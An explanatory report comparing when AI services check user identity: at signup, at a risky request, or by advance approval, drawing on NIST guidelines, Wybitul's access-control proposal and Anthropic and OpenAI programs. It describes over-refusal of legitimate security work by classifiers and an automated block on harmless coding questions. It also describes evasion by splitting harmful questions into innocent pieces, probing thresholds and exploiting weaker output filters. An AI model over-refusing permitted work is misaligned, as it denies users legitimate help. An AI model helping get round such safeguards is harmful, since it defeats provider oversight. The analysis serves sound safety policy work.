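# When an AI service should verify identity: at signup, at a risky request, or by approval in advance

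## What an identity check is and where in a user's journey it can fall

An identity check is a procedure an organisation uses to establish which real person it is dealing with. Banks run one before they open an account, and in many countries phone companies run one before they sell a SIM card. Providers of AI services have begun to run them too, because their models can have dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a model that helps one person repair a piece of software can help another break into it. A provider can check identity when a user opens an account, when a user requests something dangerous, or when a user applies for access in advance. The timing determines how many people have to prove their identity and how much else the provider knows about them when they do.

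### One user's path through a service

A freelance security tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the holes, might open an account with an email address and a phone number. The provider would then know a network address, some details of the device, and that somebody controls the inbox and the phone. These details have some value, and *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a US government standard for identity checks, recommends looking at how long a phone or email account has existed, whether the number has recently moved to another device, and whether many enrolments come from one device. None of this gives the provider the tester's name. The provider could ask for a passport now, and if it asks everybody, it is running a **signup check**, an identity check that every user must pass before using the service at all.

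Next the tester pays for a subscription. The card gives the service a billing name, and the bank that issued it has probably already identified the customer. For that reason, Temoshok and colleagues count a bank account or a mobile phone account as evidence of identity, though only "fair" evidence, the lowest of their three grades. The applicant still has to prove control of the account, for instance by reporting the amount of a tiny deposit. A card number typed into a payment form is much weaker evidence, because a stolen card works just as well until someone cancels it.

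After a few weeks the tester wants access to the API, the interface through which the tester's own programs can send requests to the model. At this point the provider could ask for a company's registration number or an identity document from the person responsible. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked developers for an identity document before giving them access to its advanced models, and it accepts each document for only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report. Once the tester has access, requests may come from software running overnight with no person at a keyboard, and the provider sees a valid key.

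Then a client hires the tester to examine a payment server, and the tester asks the model for working code to exploit a flaw in it. Before this request, the provider had little idea what the account was for. Now it has the wording of the request, the conversation so far, and the tester's own account of the job, which an attacker could easily invent. The provider can answer, refuse, or stop and ask for identification. Asking for identification at this point is a **request-time check**, an identity check that starts when a user asks for a risky capability or when the provider flags the user for risky conduct. It usually depends on a classifier, an automated filter that detects requests or answers in risky categories. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a version in which the system refuses ambiguous requests by default and tells the user which verification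 would unlock an answer.

Suppose the tester sends forty such requests in a week and the classifier flags the account. The provider must now decide, based on a pattern of conduct, whether this customer may stay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put an identity check at this point. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the documents concern a small group of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and allow those users to appeal. The tester can therefore benefit from showing a passport in a way that most people checked at signup do not.

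The tester could have avoided the interruption by applying weeks earlier, naming the capability and describing the work. This is **advance approval**, a check of identity and purpose that a user applies for before needing a specific capability. It gives the provider time to read the application and call a client. The drawback is that the provider judges a description of future work, and the actual requests may be very different.

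Real services combine these timings. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked to verify their identity when they reach certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which would limit models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. They add that a provider could also restrict anyone who often triggers its safety monitors. The disagreement over timing is therefore mostly about which moment to rely on most.

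### What happens during the check

An identity check, technically called identity proofing, establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. The best public description is the volume by Temoshok and colleagues in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines replaced a 2017 edition. US federal agencies must follow them, and private companies may adopt them.

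Temoshok and colleagues divide identity proofing into three steps. In the first, *resolution*, the provider or its contractor collects a document and enough details (name, date of birth, address, a government-issued number) to single out one person among all its users.

The next step is *validation* of the document. The tester photographs a driving licence live in the app, which makes it harder to submit an old or edited image. Software checks for signs of tampering and compares the barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. The provider then compares the details with a reliable source, such as the issuing authority's records.

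*Verification* confirms that the document belongs to the person presenting it. The tester takes a selfie, and software compares it with the portrait on the licence. Someone could fool this comparison by holding a good photograph of the licence's real owner up to the camera, so a remote check also needs to test that a live person is present. Some services do this by asking the user to turn their head or blink. If everything matches, the provider enrols the tester and binds a means of logging in, such as a security key, to the proven identity.

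NIST limits how often automated identity checks may err. The face comparison may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 attempts and wrongly reject the right person at most once in 100. The live-person test must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts. The limits for automated document inspection are far looser, allowing it to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. This matters because a forger who prints their own portrait on a false licence can pass both the face comparison and the live-person test, so only the document inspection and the comparison with outside records can catch them.

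The surer a provider wants to be of a user's identity, the more evidence it needs. NIST defines three identity assurance levels, and the option below the lowest is no identity proofing.

| Level | Documents | Where it happens | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of evidence of any grade | Remotely or on site | Mass automated enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
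| 2 | One fair and one strong piece, or two strong, or one superior | Remotely or on site | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
| 3 | As for level 2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | On site, with a trained agent attending in person or by video | Also advanced forgery, theft and deception |

"Strong" evidence carries a portrait and comes from an issuer under public oversight. "Superior" evidence also has a digital signature that the provider can verify cryptographically. The common check of one photographed licence and one selfie therefore supplies one strong piece of evidence, which is enough documentation for level 1 but not for level 2. Adding a phone account in the same name, confirmed by a code sent to that phone, would meet the documentation requirement for level 2.

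Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services let users move to a higher level of identity check after signup. The user logs in with the strongest method on the account and supplies whatever evidence is missing, and the service should avoid processing the old documents again. A provider can therefore run a light check at signup and a heavier one when the tester asks for exploit code. NIST also accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to be confident of the user's real identity, and suggests separating less sensitive functions so that people can use them with less proof.

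This supports asking late less strongly than it appears to, because NIST was addressing a different danger. *Digital Identity Risk Management* starts from the harm an intruder could do by getting into a service as a member of a particular user group, such as the technicians who run a water plant. An AI provider also has to worry about intruders, but much of its concern is what a correctly identified customer will do with the model. The assurance levels are a good measure of how confident a provider can be in a customer's identity, but they were not designed to determine how confident it should be before providing exploit code.

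### Four questions and one passport

People tend to use "verification" for four different inquiries. The tester's passport helps with them very unequally.

An identity check uses a passport, a matching selfie and a live-person test to establish who a user is, to whatever level of assurance the provider has chosen. With a name on file, the provider can recognise a banned user who comes back and can give that name to the police. Wybitul, who prices plain identity checks at under $2 per user, expects them mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

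A passport shows age and nationality, so it settles whether a person is eligible when a rule depends on either. It does not show a profession. Temoshok and colleagues place decisions about suitability or entitlement outside the scope of their standard, and Anthropic lists employee badges and student cards among the documents it will not accept. Those limits are reasonable for an identity check, but they mean the provider can't learn from one whether the tester tests systems for a living. A provider can also judge eligibility without checking identity. Wallstreetcn describes how OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from the age of the account, the hours of activity, patterns of use and the age the user gives. The company asks for a selfie or a document only if the user wants the resulting restrictions lifted.

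*Is the purpose legitimate?* Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and someone trying to modify a virus to escape immunity might ask it in the same words. For the riskiest subjects he would therefore require a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate, because users can make up anything they type into a chat. A credential is still only indirect evidence, since it shows that its holder has ordinary reasons to ask such questions but not why they are asking this one. In the tester's case, a contract in which the client permits the test is better evidence, though somebody at the provider would have to read it and believe it. A passport doesn't help establish purpose, because people with valid passports and clean records sometimes attack a former employer.

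NIST treats whether the same person is still using an account as a separate subject, with its own scale. Identity assurance is confidence that an applicant holds the claimed real-life identity, while authentication assurance is confidence that whoever logs in is the person to whom the service registered the password or key. In practice a login shows control of the key, which people can lend or sell. NIST's *Session Management* requires services to make users log in again periodically, and at the lowest level of authentication NIST recommends an interval of no more than 30 days. Continued use by the same person is harder to confirm when software accesses the account. NIST forbids services to treat an access token (the credential a program presents on a user's behalf) as a sign that the user is present, since the token may keep working long after the person has left. According to their introduction,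 the guidelines do not explicitly address API access on somebody's behalf, which is a large part of an AI provider's business. Such access also allows a proxy reseller, a middleman who can honestly pass every identity check, to send other people's requests to an AI service through accounts the middleman controls.

A signup check addresses the first of these four questions and part of the second. A request-time check may use the same passport, but the provider also sees the request, which is some evidence of the user's purpose. Advance approval can address profession and purpose directly, if the provider is willing to pay people to judge applications and the applicant is willing to wait. None of the three does much to answer the fourth question unless the provider checks again later.

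### How a check goes wrong

The *evasion rate* is the share of people a check is meant to stop who get past it. Some forge a document, and others borrow one or pay a stranger to do the face scan for them. People can also evade a request-time check by never triggering it. Wybitul describes attackers who break a harmful question into a series of mundane ones, none of which would trigger a refusal. A provider that counts only failed checks will miss these people, along with everyone whose forgery succeeded.

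A *false rejection* occurs when an identity check turns away a legitimate person. Anthropic lists blurred photographs and unreadable or expired documents among the usual reasons for failure, and some people have no acceptable document. NIST also asks organisations to count legitimate users who give up because they find the process too tiresome. Error rates for face-matching software do not include these users.

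A *false flag* is a harmless request that the classifier treats as risky. It interrupts the tester and may lead to a false rejection if the tester's licence has expired. Signup checks produce no false flags because they do not depend on requests, but they risk falsely rejecting any user, including the great majority who will never ask for anything dangerous. Advance approval adds human misjudgement to the technical errors, since a reviewer can turn down an honest tester whose paperwork seems insufficient.

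Much of the argument over when to check identity depends on four factual questions. The first is whether identifying people reduces misuse. The case for checking at signup depends on this most, because that check asks the most people for documents. The second is how often determined people evade a check, and how much money or effort that takes. The third is whom the checks shut out and whose personal data they expose. The fourth is whether a provider can recognise a risky request when it arrives. A request-time check can't work otherwise, because if the classifier misses the tester's request for exploit code, the provider won't know to ask for identification.

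## The case for verifying everyone at signup

When a service verifies everyone at signup, it has a name on file for whoever sends a dangerous request, even if its classifier misses the request. But few people have proposed checking every user of a general chatbot for this reason. Most published arguments concern customers of cloud computing firms, users of biological design tools, or a provider's heaviest users, and some of these arguments apply to chatbots better than others.

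### From cloud computing to chatbots

The idea came to AI from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and assess the risk each one poses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend this duty to firms that rent out the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with organisations developing powerful models, not individuals asking dangerous questions. They argued that identifying customers could close loopholes in export controls and give warning of sudden advances in capability.

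In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers would have to track all customers' identities, verify those of foreign customers, report certain transactions involving large AI models, and ensure that their foreign resellers ran identification programs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted.

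In January 2026, the House voted to let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American technology, including chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that entities under Chinese Communist Party control have already used American chips through the cloud, and that stopping them means requiring cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

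*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes customer checks as part of a system for halting very large training runs. It compares these checks to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the employee receives any wages. The comparison describes the purpose of a signup check well, but companies that rent thousands of chips are few and expect paperwork, which makes them very different customers from people with chatbot accounts.

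Two proposals come closer to ordinary AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls are feasible while a model is in use, defines a measure under which a platform verifies the identity of every API customer, keeps request logs that it can link to that identity, and gives regulators or auditors access to audit logs. This measure requires less than the full know-your-customer checks that banks perform. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would cover every chatbot user, but its purpose is to establish age and protect children, not to trace misuse. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Judiciary Committee by 22 votes to 0.

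AI companies have been more selective. Anthropic's announcement, which Belshaw quotes in *What you gonna do, Luke Skywalker?*, begins with a principle that would justify checking everyone: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." But Anthropic limits the checks to "a few use cases". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker Nvidia's framework, which reserves know-your-customer (KYC) screening for users with high output needs.

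### Five arguments for checking first

If somebody uses a model to plan an attack, checking identity at signup lets an investigator connect a name to the account's whole surviving history, including the first exploratory questions. Under a request-time check, a user who doesn't want to give a name can leave when asked for a passport. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose bank-style checks for AI tools that design proteins and other biological material, arguing that "monitoring without verified identities cannot enable attribution". Andreas Welsch, a commentator on business uses of AI, writes in *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* that being traceable also deters people.

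A name collected at signup is useful only while the provider still has the user's requests. Without them, the provider may know who held an account but not what they asked. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a zero-retention option, while Google's standard period is 90 days.

**Harm assembled from innocent requests.** The attackers Wybitul describes split a harmful question into mundane pieces, so they would never trigger a request-time check. They could also spread the pieces over several accounts. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) cites three Chinese AI firms that used over 24,000 accounts to harvest answers for training their own models. A signup check attaches a name to every piece and, if the names are genuine, shows the provider which accounts belong to the same person.

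Verifying identity at signup does not show whether a user's separate requests add up to anything dangerous. Feldman and colleagues write that "identity verification without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse", and they concede that careful misuse by a genuine researcher would be hard to detect even with monitoring. This argument therefore supports signup verification much more strongly as a way to help investigators reconstruct a plot than as a way to help providers interrupt one.

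If a service asks only for an email address, a banned user can return with a new one in a minute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security strategy for advanced AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that know-your-customer (KYC) checks deter malicious users, who would have to get past strict identity verification. The checks also let a provider revoke the access of anyone who tries to jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards). To try again, that person would have to defeat the identity check.

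*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a Redwood Research blog post from the time of GPT-4, gives the example of a biological weapons project that needs 100 queries, with monitoring that has only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the provider has about a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the project is complete. But that is enough only if being caught once ends the project. Somebody who could open a new account after every ban would lose about five accounts on average over 100 queries, and could still finish.

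For this reason, Redwood Research would require a document such as a passport, which makes second accounts hard to get and allows prosecution. Neither work supports checking everyone, though.

Hendrycks and colleagues would give dual-use capabilities to verified researchers, such as virologists studying pathogens, and lift safeguards for enterprise customers. Anonymous users could still open accounts, with the safeguards in place. Hendrycks and colleagues also call validating customers' information a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundaries or test of success. Redwood Research would put a passport check on a separate service for biology questions, and doubts that know-your-customer (KYC) checks are possible for a provider's main API.

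A ban also applies at only one company, so banned users can move to other models (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers share lists of people they have excluded. Such lists would be far more useful with verified names than with email addresses, but a mistaken ban would then follow an innocent person from one service to the next.

Verifying everyone at signup doesn't require the provider to recognise which requests are risky. Biology offers the best support for this argument. Software that compares a new genetic sequence with known pathogens will miss a truly novel design, and Feldman and colleagues say no current tool reliably predicts whether such a design is harmful. They would therefore also ask "whether the user generating that output is one we trust". A provider can check a verified name against government lists of sanctioned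 people and terrorist organisations, and turn away a match without reading any requests.

Somebody planning a first crime probably won't be on a list. To judge people who aren't listed, Feldman and colleagues rely on a university, company or other research institution to vouch for the researcher and the proposed use, which makes their scheme a form of advance approval. They also continue to screen outputs. If a flu vaccine developer generates something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer lets the work continue, but the same output from somebody who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes leads to a closer review. They don't extend their argument to general chatbots, which much of the public has legitimate reasons to use.

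If a government decides that only adults, or only citizens, may use a model already on the market, a provider with every user's identity documents on file could apply the rule the same day. A provider without them must either verify its users first or cut everyone off. Welsch says this is why Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model globally after the US export-control order of June 2026.

This works only if the provider has kept the relevant fact. A standard US driving licence shows age but usually not citizenship, so a provider that accepted one at signup would have to ask again if it later needed to know citizenship. To be ready for any future rule, it would have to collect details it has no use for now. Anthropic has instead committed to asking for the minimum information required, as quoted in *Why Anthropic's Identity Decision Should Matter to Every AI Operator*, a page by the identity-checking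 vendor Daon.

### What everyone else pays

The main objection is that verification would burden nearly all users to stop a very small number. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an analyst's commentary, gives the example of a sports fan who wants a summary of a team's strategy, a request that needs no more proof of identity than a web search does. Forrester expects some users to switch to services without identity checks or run models on their own machines. Welsch thinks people will be more cautious about sharing personal concerns once their chats are linked to their real names, and may use AI less.

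Supporters reply that the check happens once and costs little. Feldman and colleagues call a single access request a marginal burden and say most researchers would work without interruption afterward. They add that banks verify every customer, yet payment systems still handle enormous numbers of transactions. Wybitul estimates that a plain identity check costs under $2 per user.

At $2 per check, verifying everyone would cost a lot for each person it is meant to stop. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, as de Mello Barreto notes, and checking that many people would cost $200 million. If one user in 100,000 intended serious harm (a rate chosen only for illustration), the provider would spend $200,000 for each such user and require 99,999 other people to produce a document. That could be worth the money if it prevented a biological attack, but it is a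 lot to spend on inconveniencing a spammer. The comparison with researchers also makes signup checks seem easier to accept than they are, since researchers already seek approval for laboratory work and grants, while most chatbot users are not used to similar requirements.

The claim that one check is enough is even weaker. An account holder can pass the check and later sell the login or have it stolen. A company can also put one API key into a product with thousands of users. Daon, which sells identity checks, concedes that verifying a user at signup does not show who is accountable for current activity on the platform.

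In *LLM Compliance*, written for the identity vendor Socure, Kerber concludes that providers need identity verification to decide whom to admit, because the major publicly disclosed incidents of AI misuse ran on accounts that "had already cleared onboarding". If onboarding only meant confirming an email address or a phone number, she may be right that it was too weak. But the same incidents also fit the view that no check at signup can establish what an account will later do or who will be using it.

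When an account changes hands, most of the benefits of the signup check shrink. Investigators trace a request to the registered holder, and the provider bans that holder while the actual user looks for another account. The provider may also have checked the wrong person's name against the sanctions list and recorded the wrong person's nationality. The holder's name still has some value, because people who lend their accounts can be held accountable. Feldman and colleagues apply this kind of pressure to institutions, which could lose access for everyone if they repeatedly vouched for problematic users. The threat of losing access gives a university a strong reason to be careful, but it would do little to deter someone who sold an account for cash and never planned to use it.

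Welsch suggests that companies building products on a model could verify their own customers and pass the result to the AI provider. This would bring the check closer to the person typing, but the provider would have to trust every company in between. The provider could instead ask account holders for a new selfie every month or at every login. Banks also go beyond a single check by monitoring transactions after an account is opened. But each repeated check inconveniences harmless users, which a one-time check was supposed to avoid. The provider could spare most of them by repeating the check only when an account asks for something dangerous, but then it would again have to recognise a dangerous request.

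## The case for verifying when a risky capability is requested

A provider that verifies identity only when a user makes a risky request can ask a security tester for a passport without asking a sports fan for one. It can also match the proof to the risk, requiring none for most questions, a passport for some and a professional certificate for a few. The user can see why the passport is needed. This approach works only if the provider recognizes risky requests. Wybitul outlines how such a system might work, but presents it as a high-level proposal and has not tested it.

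### Wybitul's framework

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can type the same words, so a filter that checks only text will sometimes refuse the researcher, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, or answer the attacker, which he calls under-refusal. He therefore wants evidence from outside the chat, but only for subjects where it would change the decision.

The provider would start by working with experts in each field to sort sensitive knowledge into **content categories** by field and level of risk. Existing rules such as laboratory biosafety levels are a starting point, but they are too coarse because they mostly classify whole organisms. Growing a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge of how to obtain, cultivate and purify it, and how to run the specialised equipment. The experts would rate each piece of knowledge separately, by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons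 Convention already does something similar by listing the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Wybitul concedes that this may not separate some harmful projects from ordinary work, because ordinary work may also need every piece.

Each category then gets a verification rule. In his example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

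To apply the rules, the system classifies the model's answer as the model produces it. An attacker can disguise a question, but the answer still has to contain the information the attacker wants. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this:

- The provider could train separate models and route each user to one that matches their permissions. This is very robust, since a model can't reveal what it doesn't know, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions.
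- A separate filter could read the output. Providers already use such filters, but they have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the gap.
- The provider could confine the sensitive knowledge of each field to its own module inside a single model. Answering a virology question would switch on the virology module, and that would trigger the permission check. An attacker who found a way to keep the module off would lose the knowledge along with the check. This idea is entirely theoretical.

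The last part is a set of **graded responses**. If the system is confident that an answer is restricted, it refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock it. If it is unsure, it can let the model write the answer but keep more detailed logs and run an extra safety review before the user sees it. It can also tighten the restrictions on an account that keeps breaking the rules.

Suppose an AI service requires a biosafety certificate before it will explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and three people ask. A vaccine researcher with a certificate on file gets an answer and may never notice the check. A biology student who has shown a passport can read about CRISPR, but the service refuses this question and tells the student which certificate is missing. The third person wants to modify a virus to escape immunity and has split the project into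 mundane questions, including this one. The service refuses this person too, and clever phrasing won't help without the certificate, though a certified researcher with the same plan would get the answer.

### Whether legitimate users lose anything

Wybitul argues that a provider can introduce such checks without making any legitimate user worse off, by asking for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. Users who decline are refused, as they would have been anyway, while those who verify get an answer. He says safety need not suffer either, if the verification is strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

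This argument holds only while the provider doesn't restrict more subjects than it did before. A provider that can say "verify first" instead of "no" loses fewer customers by restricting a subject, so it may begin to restrict subjects it used to leave open. The argument also assumes that someone who declines to verify loses only one answer. If they can lose their whole account, a plain refusal would have been better for them. The claim about safety depends on how hard the credential is to forge or borrow, since anyone who does so will get answers that the provider used to give to nobody.

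The argument doesn't cover Wybitul's own example. He says today's systems refuse to help hide a virus from the immune system but answer the question about surface proteins. Requiring a certificate for that question would therefore restrict access the student already has. Wybitul accepts this, and says legitimate users would lose something even under a perfect system if it closed off knowledge that is now open. He thinks the loss is justified in pathogen biology, partly because he estimates that fewer than 1% of queries would meet any friction.

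His framework therefore contains two policies that need different evidence. A provider that offers verified users answers it now refuses to everyone has to show only that its verification is hard to cheat. A provider that requires verification for freely available answers also has to show that the requirement stops enough attackers to justify the trouble it causes everyone else.

### Step-up authentication

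Other online services have long used a version of this idea called *step-up authentication*, in which a service accepts an ordinary login for ordinary actions and asks for stronger or more recent proof for riskier ones. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), an internet standard, gives the example of an online shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a set amount.

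The user's program first sends a request with its access token. If the login behind the token was too weak or too old, the shop denies the request and returns a challenge that specifies the kind of login required, the maximum number of seconds since the last login, or both. The program then sends the user to the login system, which checks them again and issues a new token. When the program repeats its request with that token, the shop accepts it. If the user can't meet the requirement, the login system should report a failure. Otherwise it might keep issuing tokens that the shop rejects, and the program would be stuck in a loop.

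The token can record when the user last logged in, and renewing the token does not change that time. An AI provider can therefore tell when software that has run unattended for a week is relying on an old login. The provider could check the tester's passport once and afterwards ask only for a new login before each risky job. That would stop a thief who had copied the tester's key but couldn't log in, though not a proxy reseller, who can log in again whenever the provider asks.

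Bertocci and Campbell's standard doesn't specify how the service decides that a request needs more proof. A shop can compare a price with a threshold, but an AI provider has to judge what an answer could be used for, which is much harder.

### Checks that providers run now

Anthropic began rolling out identity checks on Claude in April 2026. It does not name the "certain capabilities" that lead to a check, and its routine integrity checks need not follow from any particular request, so users may not be able to tell why they were checked. The program has since expanded to businesses, which must supply a legal name, address and registration number, as well as an identity document from the person applying. It was still running in October, when *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's page about a scheme for security professionals, directed applicants to the same identity-check instructions.

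As of November 2026, OpenAI may require verification of a person, a business or both before it opens certain products, features, models or programs, according to its *API Organization Verification*. One of OpenAI's stated aims for verification in 2025 was to reduce unsafe use, Singh reports in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. The rules no longer include the 90-day interval from 2025. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access if they try to verify more.

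| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from individuals | Passport, driving licence, state or provincial identity card, national identity card | The same, plus residence permits and employment authorisation cards |
| Refused | Copies, scans and screenshots; digital or mobile identity documents; temporary paper documents; student, employee, library and bank cards | Much the same, plus US Social Security cards |
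| Selfie | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| After a failed check | Several attempts, then a help form | A retry or appeal only if the notice offers one; no manual override |

Anthropic also has a separate form for users who believe it has wrongly banned them. OpenAI is stricter about failures and gives no further details about individual decisions. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on its developer forum, a developer whose verification was locked because of a language mismatch learned that support could not reset it or allow another attempt. But a developer who fails verification keeps the access they already had. This is close to the condition Wybitul sets, although the developer may fall behind as new models arrive with the same requirement.

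OpenAI's check depends on which model a developer chooses, so it doesn't need a classifier. It is a coarse version of Wybitul's separate models, with very few divisions, which avoids the expense of maintaining dozens of versions. The drawback is that a developer who wants the best model for sorting invoices has to verify their identity just like one who wants it for finding software flaws.

**Proof of age.** OpenAI also runs a check that starts by estimating the user's age. It announced the system in January, and ChatGPT applies the safer settings when it is unsure of someone's age (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August it went further with ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version in which it enrols every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

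If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult keeps the account but loses some content, such as romantic or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the adult gets an email and a prompt to prove their age, but can ignore both and keep using the restricted version. Persona, the outside company that runs the check, deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it.

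Only some accounts can open the verification page, but users whom an updated age prediction has moved out of the adult version can open it at any time. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that the law in some places requires proof of age before a person can continue. In those places, the check does not depend on a signal.

Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, so it has no teenage version of Claude to offer someone it suspects is a minor. SQ Magazine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic asks new users to confirm their age, and that its revised privacy policy lets it ask existing users for proof if there are signs that they are under 18. A wrong guess about age can therefore have much worse consequences for an adult on Claude than on ChatGPT.

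### Probing, pressure and interruptions

When a service responds to a question by asking for identification, such as a certificate, an attacker learns that the subject is restricted and can reword the question until the service stops asking. The shop in Bertocci and Campbell's example has a similar problem. It tells the customer which login it requires but not why, yet a few trial purchases at different prices would reveal the threshold.

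An ordinary refusal reveals nearly as much, so this objection applies to any safeguard that users can see. Wybitul's design would make probing less useful. Rewording a request helps an attacker only if the filter fails to recognise the answer, and in borderline cases the system can log the exchange without asking the user for anything. An account that keeps trying may also face tighter restrictions, but these are weak without a signup check because an attacker can probe with one account and use what they learn on another.

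Some critics doubt that serious attackers would bother to probe a commercial service to learn which requests trigger an identity check. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, cites Tim Becker's view that real threat actors use models they host themselves. If he is right, it hardly matters whether they can learn this, but the check also does little to stop them.

Asking for verification after signup may also put pressure on users. At signup, a person who dislikes showing a passport can close the page and lose nothing. After a year, they may have saved conversations, paid for a subscription and built work around the service. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes a Claude account that was paused on suspicion that its owner was a child. The face check repeatedly failed to determine the owner's age,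 and the owner stood to lose their chats and the memory Claude had built up when the verification link expired after 28 days. In that position, many people would probably send whatever document the company asked for.

This is a single anecdote, and it concerns a suspended account. Users are under much less pressure when they can decline verification and keep access to everything else. ChatGPT usually works this way when a user's age is in doubt, and OpenAI lets developers who fail verification keep their other access. Providers can reduce the pressure further by letting users export their work before any deadline and by asking for less information. ChatGPT users, for instance, may cover the number on an identity document before photographing it.

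These measures don't remove the link between the document and the request. Wybitul acknowledges that his system would tie real names to what people ask, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. He recommends logging methods that protect privacy. A signup check creates the same link, but a list of people who verified to ask about viruses is much shorter than a list of all users, and more revealing about the people on it.

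The most practical complaint is that the prompt interrupts work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for interesting patterns in some new configuration options and getting an error message about restricted cyber content, with a link to an exemption request form. PiunikaWeb reported that a suspicious message could also block harmless ones later in the conversation, so researchers had to restart the session. If the tester's agent hit such a block at two in the morning, nobody would be there to take a selfie or fill in a form.

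The identity check itself is usually quick. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reported that Anthropic's instructions originally said it typically took under five minutes. Exemptions for security work take longer because someone has to assess the applicant. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, but approval can come much sooner. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. According to the newsletter, early approvals probably went to people with published work and a known employer, so a newcomer might wait longer.

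Better software could also limit what a prompt interrupts. Bertocci and Campbell point out that a program may do best to keep its old token for routine operations and use the stronger one only where a service demands it. An agent designed this way could set the blocked step aside, finish the rest of the job and leave the tester a single request to deal with in the morning. This doesn't help when the blocked step is the urgent one, so someone who has to analyse malware during an attack needs permission before the attack starts.

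## The case for approval in advance: staged access programs at AI providers

Under advance approval, a provider withholds a capability until it has approved the user's application. It can therefore ask for evidence that few people could produce halfway through a task, such as a client reference or confirmation that staff have passed background checks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built staged access programs this way, opening stronger or less restricted models to successive groups of vetted users.

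### Why refuse first

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example of an ambiguous cybersecurity request. A user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix the code or attack a system that runs it. Wybitul would ask for proof when the user makes such a request, but OpenAI chose to decide in advance who could make one.

Once professionals can apply for access, a provider can be stricter with everybody else. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). That would be hard to justify if a hospital's security team had no other way to get access.

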